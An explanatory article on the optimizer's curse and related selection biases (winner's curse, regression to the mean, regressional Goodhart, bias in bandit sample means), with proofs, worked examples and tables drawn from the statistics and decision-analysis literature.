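# The optimizer's curse and selection bias in an agent's deliberation

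## Options, estimates and limited computation

The optimizer's curse is the tendency for the option an agent picks because it has the highest estimated value to be worth less, on average, than its estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It affects any person, firm or computer program that ranks options by imperfect calculation. Related biases appear when the agent also decides, while deliberating, which options deserve more thought. All of these biases arise from the gap between an option's true value and the value the agent estimates after a limited amount of thinking.

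An agent must choose one of n options without knowing the true value μᵢ of each option i. Smith and Winkler use "true value" to mean the expected value, or expected utility, that the agent would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. In their example, reprinted in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), a firm might buy a $50,000 consulting study of its alternatives, whereas calculating the true values would cost millions.

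A true value in this sense differs from an outcome. An agent that backs a risky venture receives a realized value x, a random draw whose mean is the true value μ, and μ itself usually stays unknown. If V is the estimate, the gap x − V, which Smith and Winkler call "postdecision surprise", is the sum of luck in the outcome, x − μ, and error in the estimate, μ − V. Luck averages out over many decisions, but estimation error need not once the agent has used the estimates to choose. In 1978 Tani objected to the word "true" because a value of this kind is subjective and depends on what the decision maker knows. Smith and Winkler kept the word as natural and standard. The mathematics is the same either way, but Tani had a point, since μ is the agent's own fully worked-out opinion and may still be wrong about the world.

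What the agent can afford is some number of computations, steps of thought, search or simulation that each yield evidence about an option's value at a cost. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, treat these steps much as a statistician treats physical samples from a batch of products. Each computation is a random variable that carries information about the options' values, and running it reveals the result for a fixed price. The agent condenses its results for option i into an estimate

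Vᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is the error. Choosing computations means deciding, in the light of earlier results, which step of thought to take next and when to stop, with the aim, in the formulation of *Learning to select computations* (2017), of maximizing the reward of the resulting decision minus the cost of the computations.

### Where the error comes from

Noise in an agent's observations comes from faulty instruments or a changeable world, but deliberation can be uncertain without either. In chess, the rules and the position determine the value of every move, so a program is uncertain about a move only because it has not finished calculating.

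An agent can leave a calculation unfinished by truncating it. A game program, for example, searches a tree of move sequences to a limited depth and prunes the branches that look irrelevant. The moves it leaves out affect μ but not V. To estimate the value of the rest of the game, the program usually uses an evaluation function, a quick formula such as a count of each side's remaining pieces. The count works well in quiet positions but badly when a queen is about to be captured.

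Another way is Monte Carlo sampling, in which a program plays the game out to the end many times with randomized moves and averages the results. Hay and colleagues allowed up to 15,000 simulated games per move in their experiments with Go on a small 9×9 board. If an option succeeds with probability p, the success rate over r independent simulations has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/r). For p = 0.5, that is 0.05 with 100 simulations and 0.025 with 400, so halving the error takes four times the computation. The formula is only approximate for tree search, where the program uses the results of earlier simulations to guide later ones. Hay and colleagues point out that the values observed under a given move then drift during the search.

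Sampling error averages out over repeated simulations, but repeating a fixed-depth search with a fixed evaluation function does not reduce truncation error, because the search returns the same number every time. Truncation error is random only in the sense that the agent does not know it and it varies from option to option. Treating it as noise is a modelling choice that assumes overestimates and underestimates balance across the options the agent meets. This assumption can be wrong. For example, an evaluation function that ignores slow attacks will overvalue every position that contains one. Errors can also be correlated. Smith and Winkler mention rival plans for developing an oil field, which may all rest on one estimate of the oil in place, so that a single mistake shifts every V at once. The simplest model sets both complications aside and assumes independent errors that average zero.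 Any overestimate that remains under those assumptions must come from something other than systematic bias in the estimates.

### Two senses of "unbiased"

In classical statistics an estimate is unbiased if, for every fixed true value,

E[V | μ] = μ.

Let the agent evaluate the same option afresh many times, and the estimates average out at μ. Smith and Winkler call such estimates "conditionally unbiased". The word has another possible meaning, which reverses the conditioning:

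E[μ | V] = V.

One can check an agent's estimates by taking all the options it valued at, say, 70 and seeing whether they are worth 70 on average. The posterior mean, E[μ | V], is the expected true value given the evidence and a prior, which is the distribution of true values the agent expects before it computes anything.

The simplest model in Hay and colleagues shows that an estimate can be unbiased in the classical sense and still differ from the posterior mean. An option succeeds with unknown probability μ, which is also its true value, and the prior on μ is uniform between 0 and 1. The agent runs four simulations, counts k successes and estimates the option's value as V = k/4. The expected number of successes is 4μ whatever μ is, so V is unbiased in the classical sense, but the posterior mean of μ is (k + 1)/6.

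| Successes in four simulations | Estimate V | Expected true value given V |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

Under this prior, all five results are equally likely, so the estimates and the true values both average 0.5, and the estimates have no overall bias. But if an agent sees four successes out of four and concludes that the option is certain to succeed, it overestimates the option, which will succeed, on average, five times in six.

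Switching to the posterior mean gives up classical unbiasedness, and very good options are understated on average. For example, an option with a true value of 0.9 produces 3.6 successes on average, so its average posterior mean is 4.6/6, or about 0.77.

No cleverer estimate escapes this. Noorbaloochi and Meeden (2015), in *Unbiasedness and Bayes Estimation*, derive the known result that an estimator can have both properties only if its Bayes risk, the squared error averaged over the prior and the data, is zero. The argument is short. If E[V | μ] = μ, then E[Vμ] = E[μ²]. If E[μ | V] = V, then E[Vμ] = E[V²]. Put both into

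E[(V − μ)²] = E[V²] − 2E[Vμ] + E[μ²]

and the right-hand side vanishes. Only an agent that makes no errors at all can be unbiased both ways.

The posterior sense is the relevant one for an agent making a choice, because the agent knows V but not μ when it decides, and so should reason conditionally on V. Smith and Winkler call this "proper conditioning", in a passage quoted by a reader in the discussion under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay on their result. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (2020) goes further, arguing that once the data are in, the estimate is a fixed number, classical unbiasedness no longer means anything, and nobody can say more about the true value without specifying a prior.

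The Bayesian approach requires a justified prior, which the agent may not have. Ben-Haim raises this difficulty and turns to methods that don't assign probabilities to the true values. Classical unbiasedness has an advantage here because it depends only on how the estimating procedure behaves and holds for any population of options, whereas a posterior mean computed from a bad prior can be too high or too low. But unbiasedness is a guarantee about repeated evaluations of one fixed option, and an agent about to act on a particular estimate needs to know how good options with similar estimates tend to be.

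An unbiased estimate and the posterior mean differ less as computation grows, so an agent with unlimited computation could ignore the difference. Noorbaloochi and Meeden prove that the average squared difference goes to zero as independent samples accumulate, provided that the unbiased estimate converges on the truth. In the simulation example, the posterior mean after r simulations gives the observed success rate a weight of r/(r + 2), which is 0.67 after four simulations and 0.98 after a hundred.

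### The normal model and regression to the mean

A model with bell curves puts all this into one formula. Suppose the true values of options of some kind follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and that V, given μ, is normal with mean μ and error variance s². Precision is one divided by the variance. As the lecture notes *Bayesian Inference* show, the precisions of prior and data add up, and the posterior mean is the average of m and V weighted by their precisions:

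E[μ | V] = (m/τ² + V/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²) = m + b(V − m), with b = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The posterior variance is bs², which is smaller than both τ² and s². The estimates have variance τ² + s², so b is the fraction of that variance that comes from real differences between options, and the remaining 1 − b comes from error.

Suppose m = 50, τ = 10, and the agent estimates an option's value at 70. If the error standard deviation is 5, b is 0.8 and the option's expected value is 66. If it is 10, b is 0.5 and the expected value is 60. If it is 20, b is 0.2 and the expected value is 54. The same estimate should therefore raise the agent's expectation by a lot or by very little, depending on how much computation produced it.

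*SAGE* (2026), a method for finding better prompts for language models, applies this formula to measured improvements. The fitted prior had a mean improvement of 1.02% and a standard deviation of 1.88%. The measurement noise was larger than that standard deviation, so b was below one half, and the adjustment kept less than half of any measured improvement beyond 1.02%.

The same rule holds in the simulation example, although neither the prior nor the errors are normally distributed. A uniform prior has variance 1/12, and the error variance of a success rate over r simulations, averaged over that prior, is 1/(6r). Putting these into the formula for b gives r/(r + 2), the weight found above.

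An agent that declines to state a prior and takes its estimates at face value still acts as though it had one. Taking V at face value means setting b = 1 in the formula. If the estimates contain any error, this requires an infinite τ², which assumes that true values are spread without limit, and that assumption is implausible for most sets of options.

Given an estimate V, its expected excess over the true value is

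E[V − μ | V] = (1 − b)(V − m).

Estimates above the prior mean m are too high on average and estimates below it are too low, an effect called regression to the mean. If m = 50 and the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 10, an estimate of 70 is too high by 10 on average and an estimate of 30 is too low by 10. This happens because options with values near m are more common than options with values far from it. An estimate of 70 may come from an option worth 60 with an error of +10, or from an option worth 80 with an error of −10. The two errors are equally likely, but under this prior options worth about 60 are about 55 times as common as options worth about 80.

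If the agent evaluates the same option again with an independent error, the new estimate has an expected value of m + b(V − m), because the second error is not expected to be as favourable as the first. This happens without anything pushing the options toward the middle. The options that score highest in the second round also had lower scores, on average, in the first, and the overall spread of the estimates is the same in both rounds.

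Francis Galton understood the geometry in the 1880s. Stigler (1990), in *The 1988 Neyman Memorial Lecture*, uses it to explain why statisticians can improve on unadjusted estimates. A plot of true values against estimates has two regression lines. The line for predicting the estimate V from the true value μ is V = μ, while the line for predicting μ from V is flatter, with slope b when μ is on the vertical axis. Someone who takes each estimate at face value is using the first line, which Stigler calls the "wrong" regression line. It predicts V from μ, but here V is known and μ is not. By 1923 the educational psychologist Truman Kelley was treating test results as fallible measurements of a pupil's true score and adjusting them toward the group average.

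Regression to the mean applies to any estimate above m, however the agent came to consider it, and an agent that picks the highest of several estimates will usually pick one above m. Zero-mean errors are enough to cause disappointment, without any strategic motive. The abstract of *The optimizer's curse* attributes the disappointment to selection by optimization rather than to any inherent bias in the estimates.

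## Why the chosen option is overestimated

In the normal model, an estimate is too high on average when it lies above the prior mean, so the argument depends on a prior over true values. Smith and Winkler proved without a prior that if every estimate is unbiased given the true values, the highest one will on average exceed the true value of its option. This holds for any true values and any distribution of errors, unless the errors never change which option ranks first.

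### The theorem and its proof

An agent has n options with true values μ₁, …, μₙ and estimates V₁, …, Vₙ. Each estimate satisfies E[Vᵢ | μ] = μᵢ, where μ without a subscript now stands for the whole list of true values. The agent picks the option with the highest estimate. Let k be the option it picks and t the option that is truly best. The theorem is

E[Vₖ − μₖ | μ] ≥ 0.

The difference Vₖ − μₖ is the agent's disappointment, leaving aside luck in the outcome. Ben-Haim gives a short proof, which rests on two comparisons:

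Vₖ − μₖ ≥ Vₖ − μₜ ≥ Vₜ − μₜ.

The difference Vₖ − μₖ is at least Vₖ − μₜ, because option t has the highest true value. In turn, Vₖ − μₜ is at least Vₜ − μₜ, because the agent picked k and so no option had a higher estimate. Both inequalities hold whatever the errors turn out to be, so they also hold on average. The estimate of option t is unbiased, so the average of Vₜ − μₜ is zero, and the average of Vₖ − μₖ is therefore at least zero.

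The errors help determine which option is k, so unbiased estimates do not make k's expected disappointment zero. Any given option's error averages zero, but the agent is more likely to pick the option when that error is favourable. The errors don't affect which option is t, because that depends only on the true values. An agent that chose by tossing a coin or by alphabetical order would have no disappointment on average, even with the same estimates.

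If another option's estimate might exceed t's, the second comparison is sometimes strict and the expected disappointment is greater than zero. An agent avoids this expected disappointment only if its errors never raise another option's estimate above t's, for example because they are small compared with the gaps between options or shift every estimate by the same amount.

For the proof to hold, only the estimate of the truly best option has to be unbiased. The errors don't have to be independent, normal or equal in size. A firm could undervalue every project except the best one and still be disappointed on average by the one it picks.

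The theorem requires unbiased estimates. An agent that gives more computation to options that look promising may no longer have them, and posterior means are not unbiased in this sense, so the theorem does not cover either case. If an agent minimizes costs instead, the option with the lowest estimated cost will on average cost more than its estimate.

### Three equal options

Smith and Winkler illustrate the theorem with three options that are all worth zero. The errors in the agent's estimates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The agent's expected disappointment is the average value of the highest of the three errors, which is 0.85.

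The highest of three independent standard normal draws averages about 0.85. For any three numbers, the distances between the three pairs add up to twice the distance from the lowest to the highest. The difference between two of the draws has a standard deviation of √2, so its average absolute value is 2/√π, or about 1.13. The three distances therefore add up to about 3.39 on average, which puts the highest draw an average of 1.69 above the lowest. Because the distribution is symmetric around zero, the highest draw averages half of that, 0.85, and the lowest averages −0.85.

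The agent overestimates its chosen option in seven evaluations out of eight, because it avoids doing so only when all three errors are negative. Its estimates taken together are still accurate on average. The middle estimate's error averages zero, and the lowest estimate is on average too low by as much as the highest is too high. The agent is therefore too pessimistic, on average, about the two options it rejects.

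The overestimate grows in proportion to the size of the errors. If a firm estimates the value of three equally good projects, and its errors have a standard deviation of $10 million, its estimate for the project it picks will be about $8.5 million too high on average.

### More options

With more options, the agent has more chances of a large favourable error. Smith and Winkler calculated the expected disappointment for up to ten equal options, again in units of the error's standard deviation:

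| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected disappointment | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Each added option increases the expected overestimate by less than the one before. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook by Russell and Norvig, who put the overestimate for 30 options at about two standard deviations.

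A simple bound describes the growth. Let M be the largest of n normal errors, each with mean zero and standard deviation s. The agent's disappointment is the error of one option, so it can't exceed M. For any positive number λ,

exp(λE[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ n · exp(λ²s²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality, by which the exponential of an average is no greater than the average of the exponentials. The second replaces the exponential of the largest error with the sum over all n errors. Taking logarithms and setting λ = √(2 ln n)/s gives

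E[M] ≤ s√(2 ln n).

For a thousand options the bound is 3.7 standard deviations, and for a million it is 5.3. Reducing the errors therefore does more than shortening the list. Halving s halves the disappointment among equal options, while cutting the list from ten options to five reduces it by only a quarter. This slow growth depends on the errors being normally distributed. If very large errors are more common than that, the expected disappointment can grow much faster with n.

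An agent can also accumulate the same bias over many small choices. Rogard, Gelman and Lu studied this case in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees* (2007), independently of Smith and Winkler. Chance first puts the agent in one of many situations, and the agent then chooses between two options. To value the whole plan, the agent might take the higher estimate in each situation and average the results. Averaging usually removes random error, but it doesn't remove this bias, because the higher estimate is too high in expectation in every situation. If the two options are always equally good and their errors are independent and standard normal, the agent overestimates the plan's value by 0.56 on average, whether the plan covers ten situations or ten thousand.

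### Correlated errors

Smith and Winkler expect errors to be positively correlated in practice because rival options often share an assumption, as the oil-field plans do. This correlation makes the expected disappointment smaller.

In a simple example, an agent chooses whichever of two equally good options has the higher estimate. It is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate each option by a fixed amount d. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the agent overestimates its chosen option by an average of 0.75d − 0.25d, or 0.5d. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are too high half the time and both are too low half the time, so the average overestimate is zero. If the errors always have opposite signs, one estimate is always too high, so the agent overestimates its chosen option by d every time.

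The normal case has a simple formula. Suppose every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, which is not negative. Each error then behaves like the sum of a shared part, with variance ρs², and a separate part, with variance (1 − ρ)s². The shared part moves all the estimates together, so it cannot change which one is highest, and it averages zero. Only the separate parts produce disappointment, which for three equal options is

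0.85 · s · √(1 − ρ).

A correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 0.85s to 0.60s, and a correlation of 0.9 to 0.27s.

Correlation does not make any single estimate more accurate. A company that overestimates the oil in a field will be disappointed whichever plan it picks, and one that underestimates the oil will be pleasantly surprised. The average disappointment across decisions is close to zero, but individual decisions can still go badly wrong.

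Errors can also be negatively correlated, for instance when a fund compares an airline with an oil producer. A mistaken forecast of the oil price makes one look better and the other worse, and the fund tends to choose the one it has overestimated.

### The chosen option, the best option and regret

When the options are not equally good, three quantities are easy to confuse:

- The value of the chosen option is μₖ, what the agent actually gets, apart from luck.
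- The value of the best option is μₜ, what it would get if it always ranked the options correctly.
- Regret is the difference μₜ − μₖ, the value the agent loses by choosing the wrong option.

Disappointment differs from all three because it compares the chosen option with its own estimate. (Ben-Haim calls disappointment "regret", which is a different usage from the one here.) The quantities fit together in one equation:

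Vₖ − μₖ = (Vₖ − μₜ) + (μₜ − μₖ).

The first bracket is the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the value of the best option. The second is regret, the amount by which the value of the best option exceeds the value of the option the agent picked. Neither is negative on average. The highest estimate is therefore too high on average even as an estimate of the best option's value, and when there is some regret, it exceeds the value of the picked option by even more.

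Smith and Winkler (2006) explored this with three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with independent standard normal errors, but understated the expected disappointment for every Δ above zero. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants noticed the problem, and Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007. In the table below, the first four columns come from the correction. The last column follows from the formula Δ[Φ(−Δ/√2) + Φ(−√2Δ)], where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and the two terms are the chances that the middle and the worst option, respectively, get a higher estimate than the best.

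| Gap Δ | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment (corrected) | Expected disappointment (printed in 2006) | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The expected disappointment falls as the gap grows, because the agent picks the best option more often and the estimate of that option is unbiased. But it falls much more slowly than the printed figures suggest. At a gap of 2, twice the standard deviation of the errors, it is 0.21, not the printed 0.05. The wrong figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim's 2019 notes repeat them.

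Smith and Winkler attribute the mistake only to "an error in the simulation model", but the simulation seems to have subtracted the value of the best option instead of the value of the chosen one. In every row, adding the expected regret to the printed figure gives the corrected figure to within 0.02, so the printed figures are very close to the average of Vₖ − μₜ, which is what this error would produce.

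Disappointment is highest when the options are equal, but regret is then zero, since the agent loses nothing by picking any of them. Regret peaks at a gap of about 0.8, where mistakes are still common and each one loses the agent some value. A large disappointment is therefore poor evidence that the agent chose badly.

In general, the agent's disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values. Its disappointment is the error of the option it picks, and it is certain to pick the option with the largest error only when the true values are equal. The agent therefore can't just subtract 0.85 standard deviations from the highest of three estimates, because the right amount depends on the gaps between the true values, which it does not know.

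### Earlier statements of the effect

Smith and Winkler cite two earlier papers that described the effect before it had a name. K. C. Brown described it in a 1974 note in the *Journal of Finance* on revenue estimates for investment projects. Firms adopt projects with high estimates and reject the rest, so the estimates for adopted projects look too optimistic when firms check them later.

In Brown's case, the firm compares each project with a threshold instead of with other projects. The theorem still applies if doing nothing counts as an option whose value the firm knows exactly. Suppose a project is worth the same as doing nothing and its estimate has a standard normal error. The firm adopts the project half the time, and when it does, the estimate is too high by 0.80 on average. Averaged over all the firm's decisions, including those to do nothing, the disappointment is 0.40.

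J. Richard Harrison and James March gave a more formal treatment in 1984, in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises*. Smith and Winkler took the phrase "postdecision surprise" from them and added the name "optimizer's curse". They argued that people working in decision analysis and management science did not understand the effect well.

Twenty years later, evaluations open to this bias are still common in the journal where their paper appeared. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) identifies 55 papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that fit a model to data, use it to find a better policy and report how much the policy would improve results. Of these, 53 used a model to evaluate the policy in a way that leaves the estimate open to the bias, and 35 of those used exactly the same model to choose and evaluate the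 policy. Only nine of the 53 gave a confidence interval for the improvement. The survey does not establish how large the bias was in any of these papers.

Bastani and colleagues also ran a simulation based on programmes that match refugees to cities to raise employment. They built artificial data in which no assignment could do better than a random one, then applied a published method, which gave an estimated gain of around 60%. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%. The method could therefore have produced figures of that size without any real gain, though this doesn't prove that the real gains are zero. The theorem explains only part of the result, because systematic errors in a fitted model can also create false gains, as Bastani and colleagues show.

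### The winner's curse in auctions

E. C. Capen, R. V. Clapp and W. M. Campbell, three petroleum engineers, described the winner's curse in 1971 to explain why oil companies earned so little on offshore leases. When several companies estimate the value of the same tract, the one with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. Even if the estimates are right on average, the winner's is usually too high. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) develops a model that supports this hypothesis and extends it to more general conditions.

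The mathematics is the same as in the equal-options example. If three companies make independent, unbiased estimates of one tract's value, with normal errors of equal size, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. But in the auction many agents estimate one object and each sees only its own estimate, whereas in the optimizer's curse one agent sees all the estimates of many objects.

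The auction curse also depends on how the bidders bid. Overestimating a tract costs the winner money only if its bid is too high, and a careful company can bid below its estimate because it knows it wins mainly when it has overestimated. The curse also requires the object to have a similar value for every bidder. If bidders want a painting only for their own enjoyment, and each knows how much that enjoyment is worth, the highest bidder may simply be the one who likes it most. In the optimizer's curse, an agent overestimates the option it picks even when it has no rivals and the options are free.

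The terminology varies. Statisticians use "winner's curse" for the inflated estimate of any effect that a researcher selected because it looked large, while Bastani and colleagues use it for what Smith and Winkler call the optimizer's curse.

### Survivorship bias

Survivorship bias arises when people draw conclusions from a group after some of its members have dropped out because of poor results. For example, an investor who looks only at funds that still exist will overestimate how well funds do in general, because many of the worst have closed. Smith and Winkler treat the optimizer's curse as an extreme case of this in which only one option survives.

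The comparison works when the survivors survived partly because of lucky errors, but survivorship bias can also occur without any estimation error. The investor may know the exact return of every surviving fund and go wrong only in assuming that the closed funds did equally well. Adding the missing data on the closed funds corrects this. An agent with the optimizer's curse already has estimates for every option it rejected. Its mistake is in its estimate for the option it chose, and it has to adjust that estimate to correct the mistake.

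### Regressional Goodhart

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish several ways this happens in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The regressional kind occurs whenever a proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that picks players by height alone.

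The optimizer's curse is the special case of regressional Goodhart in which the proxy is an estimate of the goal, measured in the same units. Height is not an estimate of skill, so when a team picks the tallest player, there is no estimated skill for the player to fall short of. The team can still lose by its choice, because a shorter player may be better. If the coach knows exactly how skill varies with height, the coach can predict the tallest player's skill correctly on average, which removes the overestimate. But a team that picks by height will still miss better players who are shorter. Regressional Goodhart therefore includes regret that remains after the agent has removed the optimizer's curse.

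Another kind, extremal Goodhart, occurs when optimization pushes the agent into conditions where the proxy no longer has its usual relationship to the goal. A chess program has this problem if its evaluation function works in ordinary positions but fails in the strange ones its search leads it into. Smith and Winkler's examples don't have this problem, because the errors follow the same distribution however high the estimates are.

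## What changes when promising options get more computation

Smith and Winkler's theorem requires unbiased estimates. An agent whose simulations are right on average can guarantee this by fixing in advance how many simulations each option gets. Few agents do so, because it wastes computation on options that already look bad. A Go program that loses nine of its first ten simulated games after a move will spend most of its remaining simulations on other moves. The number of simulations used for each estimate then depends on their results, which makes the estimates biased.

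Earlier results can influence which option to examine next, when to stop deliberating, and which option to pick at the end. In Smith and Winkler's examples, they influence only the final pick. Statisticians study all three decisions in a model called the multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses which slot machine arm to pull and receives a random reward. Here each arm is an option, and each pull is a computation that returns a random result with mean μ. An option's estimate V is its sample mean, the average of its results. The model assumes that an option's results are independent draws from one fixed distribution, which is only roughly true of tree search.

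### Examining the leaders

An agent that favours promising options will, on average, underestimate every one of them. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved this for an agent that takes a fixed total number of samples and chooses each one by a rule that meets two conditions:

- Exploit: if the rule selects an option, it would also select it if that option's sample mean were higher and everything else, including its number of samples, were the same.
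- Independence of irrelevant options: when the rule passes over an option, that option's results make no difference to which of the others it selects.

Under these conditions, E[V] ≤ μ for every option. The two sides are equal only if the number of samples an option gets does not depend on its own results. With two options, the Exploit condition alone is enough.

Many standard rules meet both conditions. The greedy rule always samples the option with the highest average so far. The ε-greedy rule does the same but occasionally chooses at random. Upper confidence bound (UCB) rules add a bonus to each option's average and sample the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options with fewer samples.

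The bias arises because the agent corrects many of its overestimates but leaves many of its underestimates alone. If an option's early results average above μ, the agent examines it further, and the new results, which average μ, pull the estimate back down. If the early results average below μ, the agent turns to other options and the low estimate remains, sometimes permanently.

Nie and colleagues ran several sampling rules 10,000 times each on five options with different values, taking 100 samples per run. At least three of the five estimates were too low in 66% of runs under the greedy rule and in 74% under lil'UCB, a UCB rule. If the errors had been independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, this would have happened in 50% of runs.

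The theorem applies to an option and a time that are both fixed in advance. For this reason, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, called the earlier paper's title "unfortunately misleading for practitioners". A practitioner usually wants to know the value of an option that did well, often after an experiment that ended because the results were good enough. Choosing the option and stopping the experiment based on good results both push the estimate upward. The criticism is fair to the title but less fair to the paper, whose discussion section states that the option that looks best in a given run is still likely to be overestimated. Which option looks best varies from run to run, so the estimate of each option can be too low on average while the estimate of whichever option looks best is too high.

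### A formula for any fixed option

Shin and colleagues give an exact expression for the bias for a single option chosen in advance. Let N be the number of computations the agent has run on that option by the time it stops, and let S be the sum of their results, so that V = S/N. The expression requires N to be at least one and to have a finite mean.

The agent decides on each computation before it sees the result. Whatever has happened so far, the next result for this option therefore has mean μ, and adding up all the results gives

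E[S] = μE[N].

This is a version of Wald's identity, a classical result about sums with a random number of terms. Since S = VN, it follows that E[VN] = μE[N]. By the definition of covariance,

Cov(V, N) = E[VN] − E[V]E[N] = (μ − E[V])E[N],

and so

E[V] − μ = −Cov(V, N)/E[N].

The estimate is too low on average if high estimates tend to come with many computations, which makes the covariance positive, and too high if they tend to come with few.

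The formula is easier to understand if we imagine many deliberations about the same option. Averaging all the individual simulation results would give μ, because no single result is biased. Averaging the final estimates instead gives a deliberation of three simulations the same weight as one of three thousand. When the long deliberations are the ones that went well, this gives the good results too little weight.

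Bowden and Trippa (2015), in *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials*, had already studied this bias in trials that assign more patients to a treatment as evidence in its favour grows. They found that the bias was small and, under mild assumptions, never positive. Shin and colleagues credit them with a similar formula for trials of fixed length and extend it to agents whose stopping time depends on the results.

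How large the downward bias is depends on how strongly the agent reacts to each result. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, work this out for UCB1, a rule that selects the option with the highest value of

V + √(2 ln t / N)

at step t. Suppose m options tie for best and σ is the standard deviation of a single result. After a large number T of computations, the estimate of each of these options is too low by about

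2(1 − 1/m)σ/√(2 ln T)

standard errors, where a standard error is the typical size of the random error in an average of that many independent results. For two options that each succeed half the time, σ is 0.5, and the formula gives 0.12 standard errors after 10,000 computations and a little under 0.10 after a million. Wang and colleagues describe the bias as comparable to the standard error, which is true of the rate at which the two shrink, but in this example it is only about a tenth as large. It matters because it persists. A hundredfold increase in computation removes less than a fifth of it, measured in standard errors.

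When one option is clearly best, the bias in its estimate fades much faster, because that option soon receives nearly all the samples regardless of its latest results. Clearly worse options get few samples, so random error affects their estimates more than this bias does. A larger bonus for neglected options reduces the bias by making sample counts depend less on luck, but it also gives poor options more samples.

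Even if every estimate is too low, the agent may exaggerate the difference between two options. *A burn-in(g) question*, a study of clinical trials that shift patients toward the treatment that is doing better, found that the estimated advantage of one treatment over the other was mostly too large. This is probably because the weaker treatment gets fewer patients, so later results have less chance to correct a bad start. Dividing patients equally for longer at the start of the trial generally reduced the error.

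An agent can still learn an option's value eventually. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019), a companion paper by Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, gives conditions under which the sample mean converges to the true mean even when sampling, stopping and choosing all depend on the results.

### Stopping on good news

An agent that stops when it likes what it sees has the opposite bias. In an example from Shin and colleagues, the agent samples an option until its first success. If the success comes on try N, the observed success rate is 1/N. For an option that succeeds half the time, the average of 1/N is

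1/2 + (1/2)(1/4) + (1/3)(1/8) + … = ln 2 ≈ 0.69,

so the agent overestimates the option by 0.19. The covariance formula gives the same answer. High success rates come from short runs, so the covariance is negative, about −0.39, and dividing by the average run of two tries gives a bias of +0.19.

Norman Starr and Michael Woodroofe proved in 1968 that if an agent stops sampling an option the first time its average crosses an upper boundary fixed in advance, and the average is certain to cross eventually, then the average at that moment is too high in expectation, whatever the shape of the boundary. This happens because an agent that crosses early stops before further results can dilute its lucky ones, while an agent that starts badly keeps sampling, which brings its low average back up.

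A real agent also runs out of time. Suppose it tries the same option, which has a true success rate of 0.5, until it succeeds or has tried twice. It records a rate of 1 with probability 1/2, a rate of 0.5 with probability 1/4 and a rate of 0 with probability 1/4. The average is 0.625, which is too high by 0.125. In the runs where the agent never succeeds, however, its estimate is 0, which is too low by 0.5.

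Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that this reversal holds generally for tests with an upper boundary and a time limit. They describe a company that tests prototypes of an online service and keeps those whose average revenue crosses the boundary in time. The company's estimates are too high on average across all its tests, but too low on average for the prototypes it dropped. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the dropped prototypes are even worse than they looked.

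In the same paper, an agent samples two options alternately and stops as soon as one is far enough ahead. When it stops for this reason, it overestimates the leading option and underestimates the other, which exaggerates the gap between them. This happens even if the two options are equally good. Whether the agent should have stopped then is a separate question, which depends on the resources that more computation would have used.

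### The option the agent picks

The covariance formula applies to an option named in advance, but the agent picks an option because of its results. Shin and colleagues therefore prove a more general theorem about the sign of the bias.

We can imagine that each option has a list of every result the agent could obtain for it, and that each computation reads the next entry. Let X be one entry on option k's list, with all the other entries held fixed. If the agent reads X, the entry contributes X − μ, multiplied by a weight, to the error V − μ of the option the agent finally picks. The weight is 1/N if that option is k and zero otherwise. Whether the agent reads X depends only on what it read before.

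If raising X never lowers the weight, high values of X count at least as much as low ones. The average contribution is then zero or more, and the agent on average overestimates k when it picks k. If raising X never increases the weight, the agent on average underestimates k instead. Each of the three decisions affects the weight in its own way:

| What the agent does | Effect of a better result for option k | Bias from this decision alone |
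|---|---|---|
| Examines the leaders more | More computations on k, so a smaller 1/N | Downward |
| Stops on good news | Fewer computations on k, so a larger 1/N | Upward |
| Picks the leader | The weight can rise from zero to 1/N | Upward |

Shin and colleagues call such rules "optimistic". Their theorem assumes only that the results have finite means and that the number of samples meets some mild conditions. When an agent combines the rules, a better result can both raise and lower the weight, and the net bias can be positive or negative.

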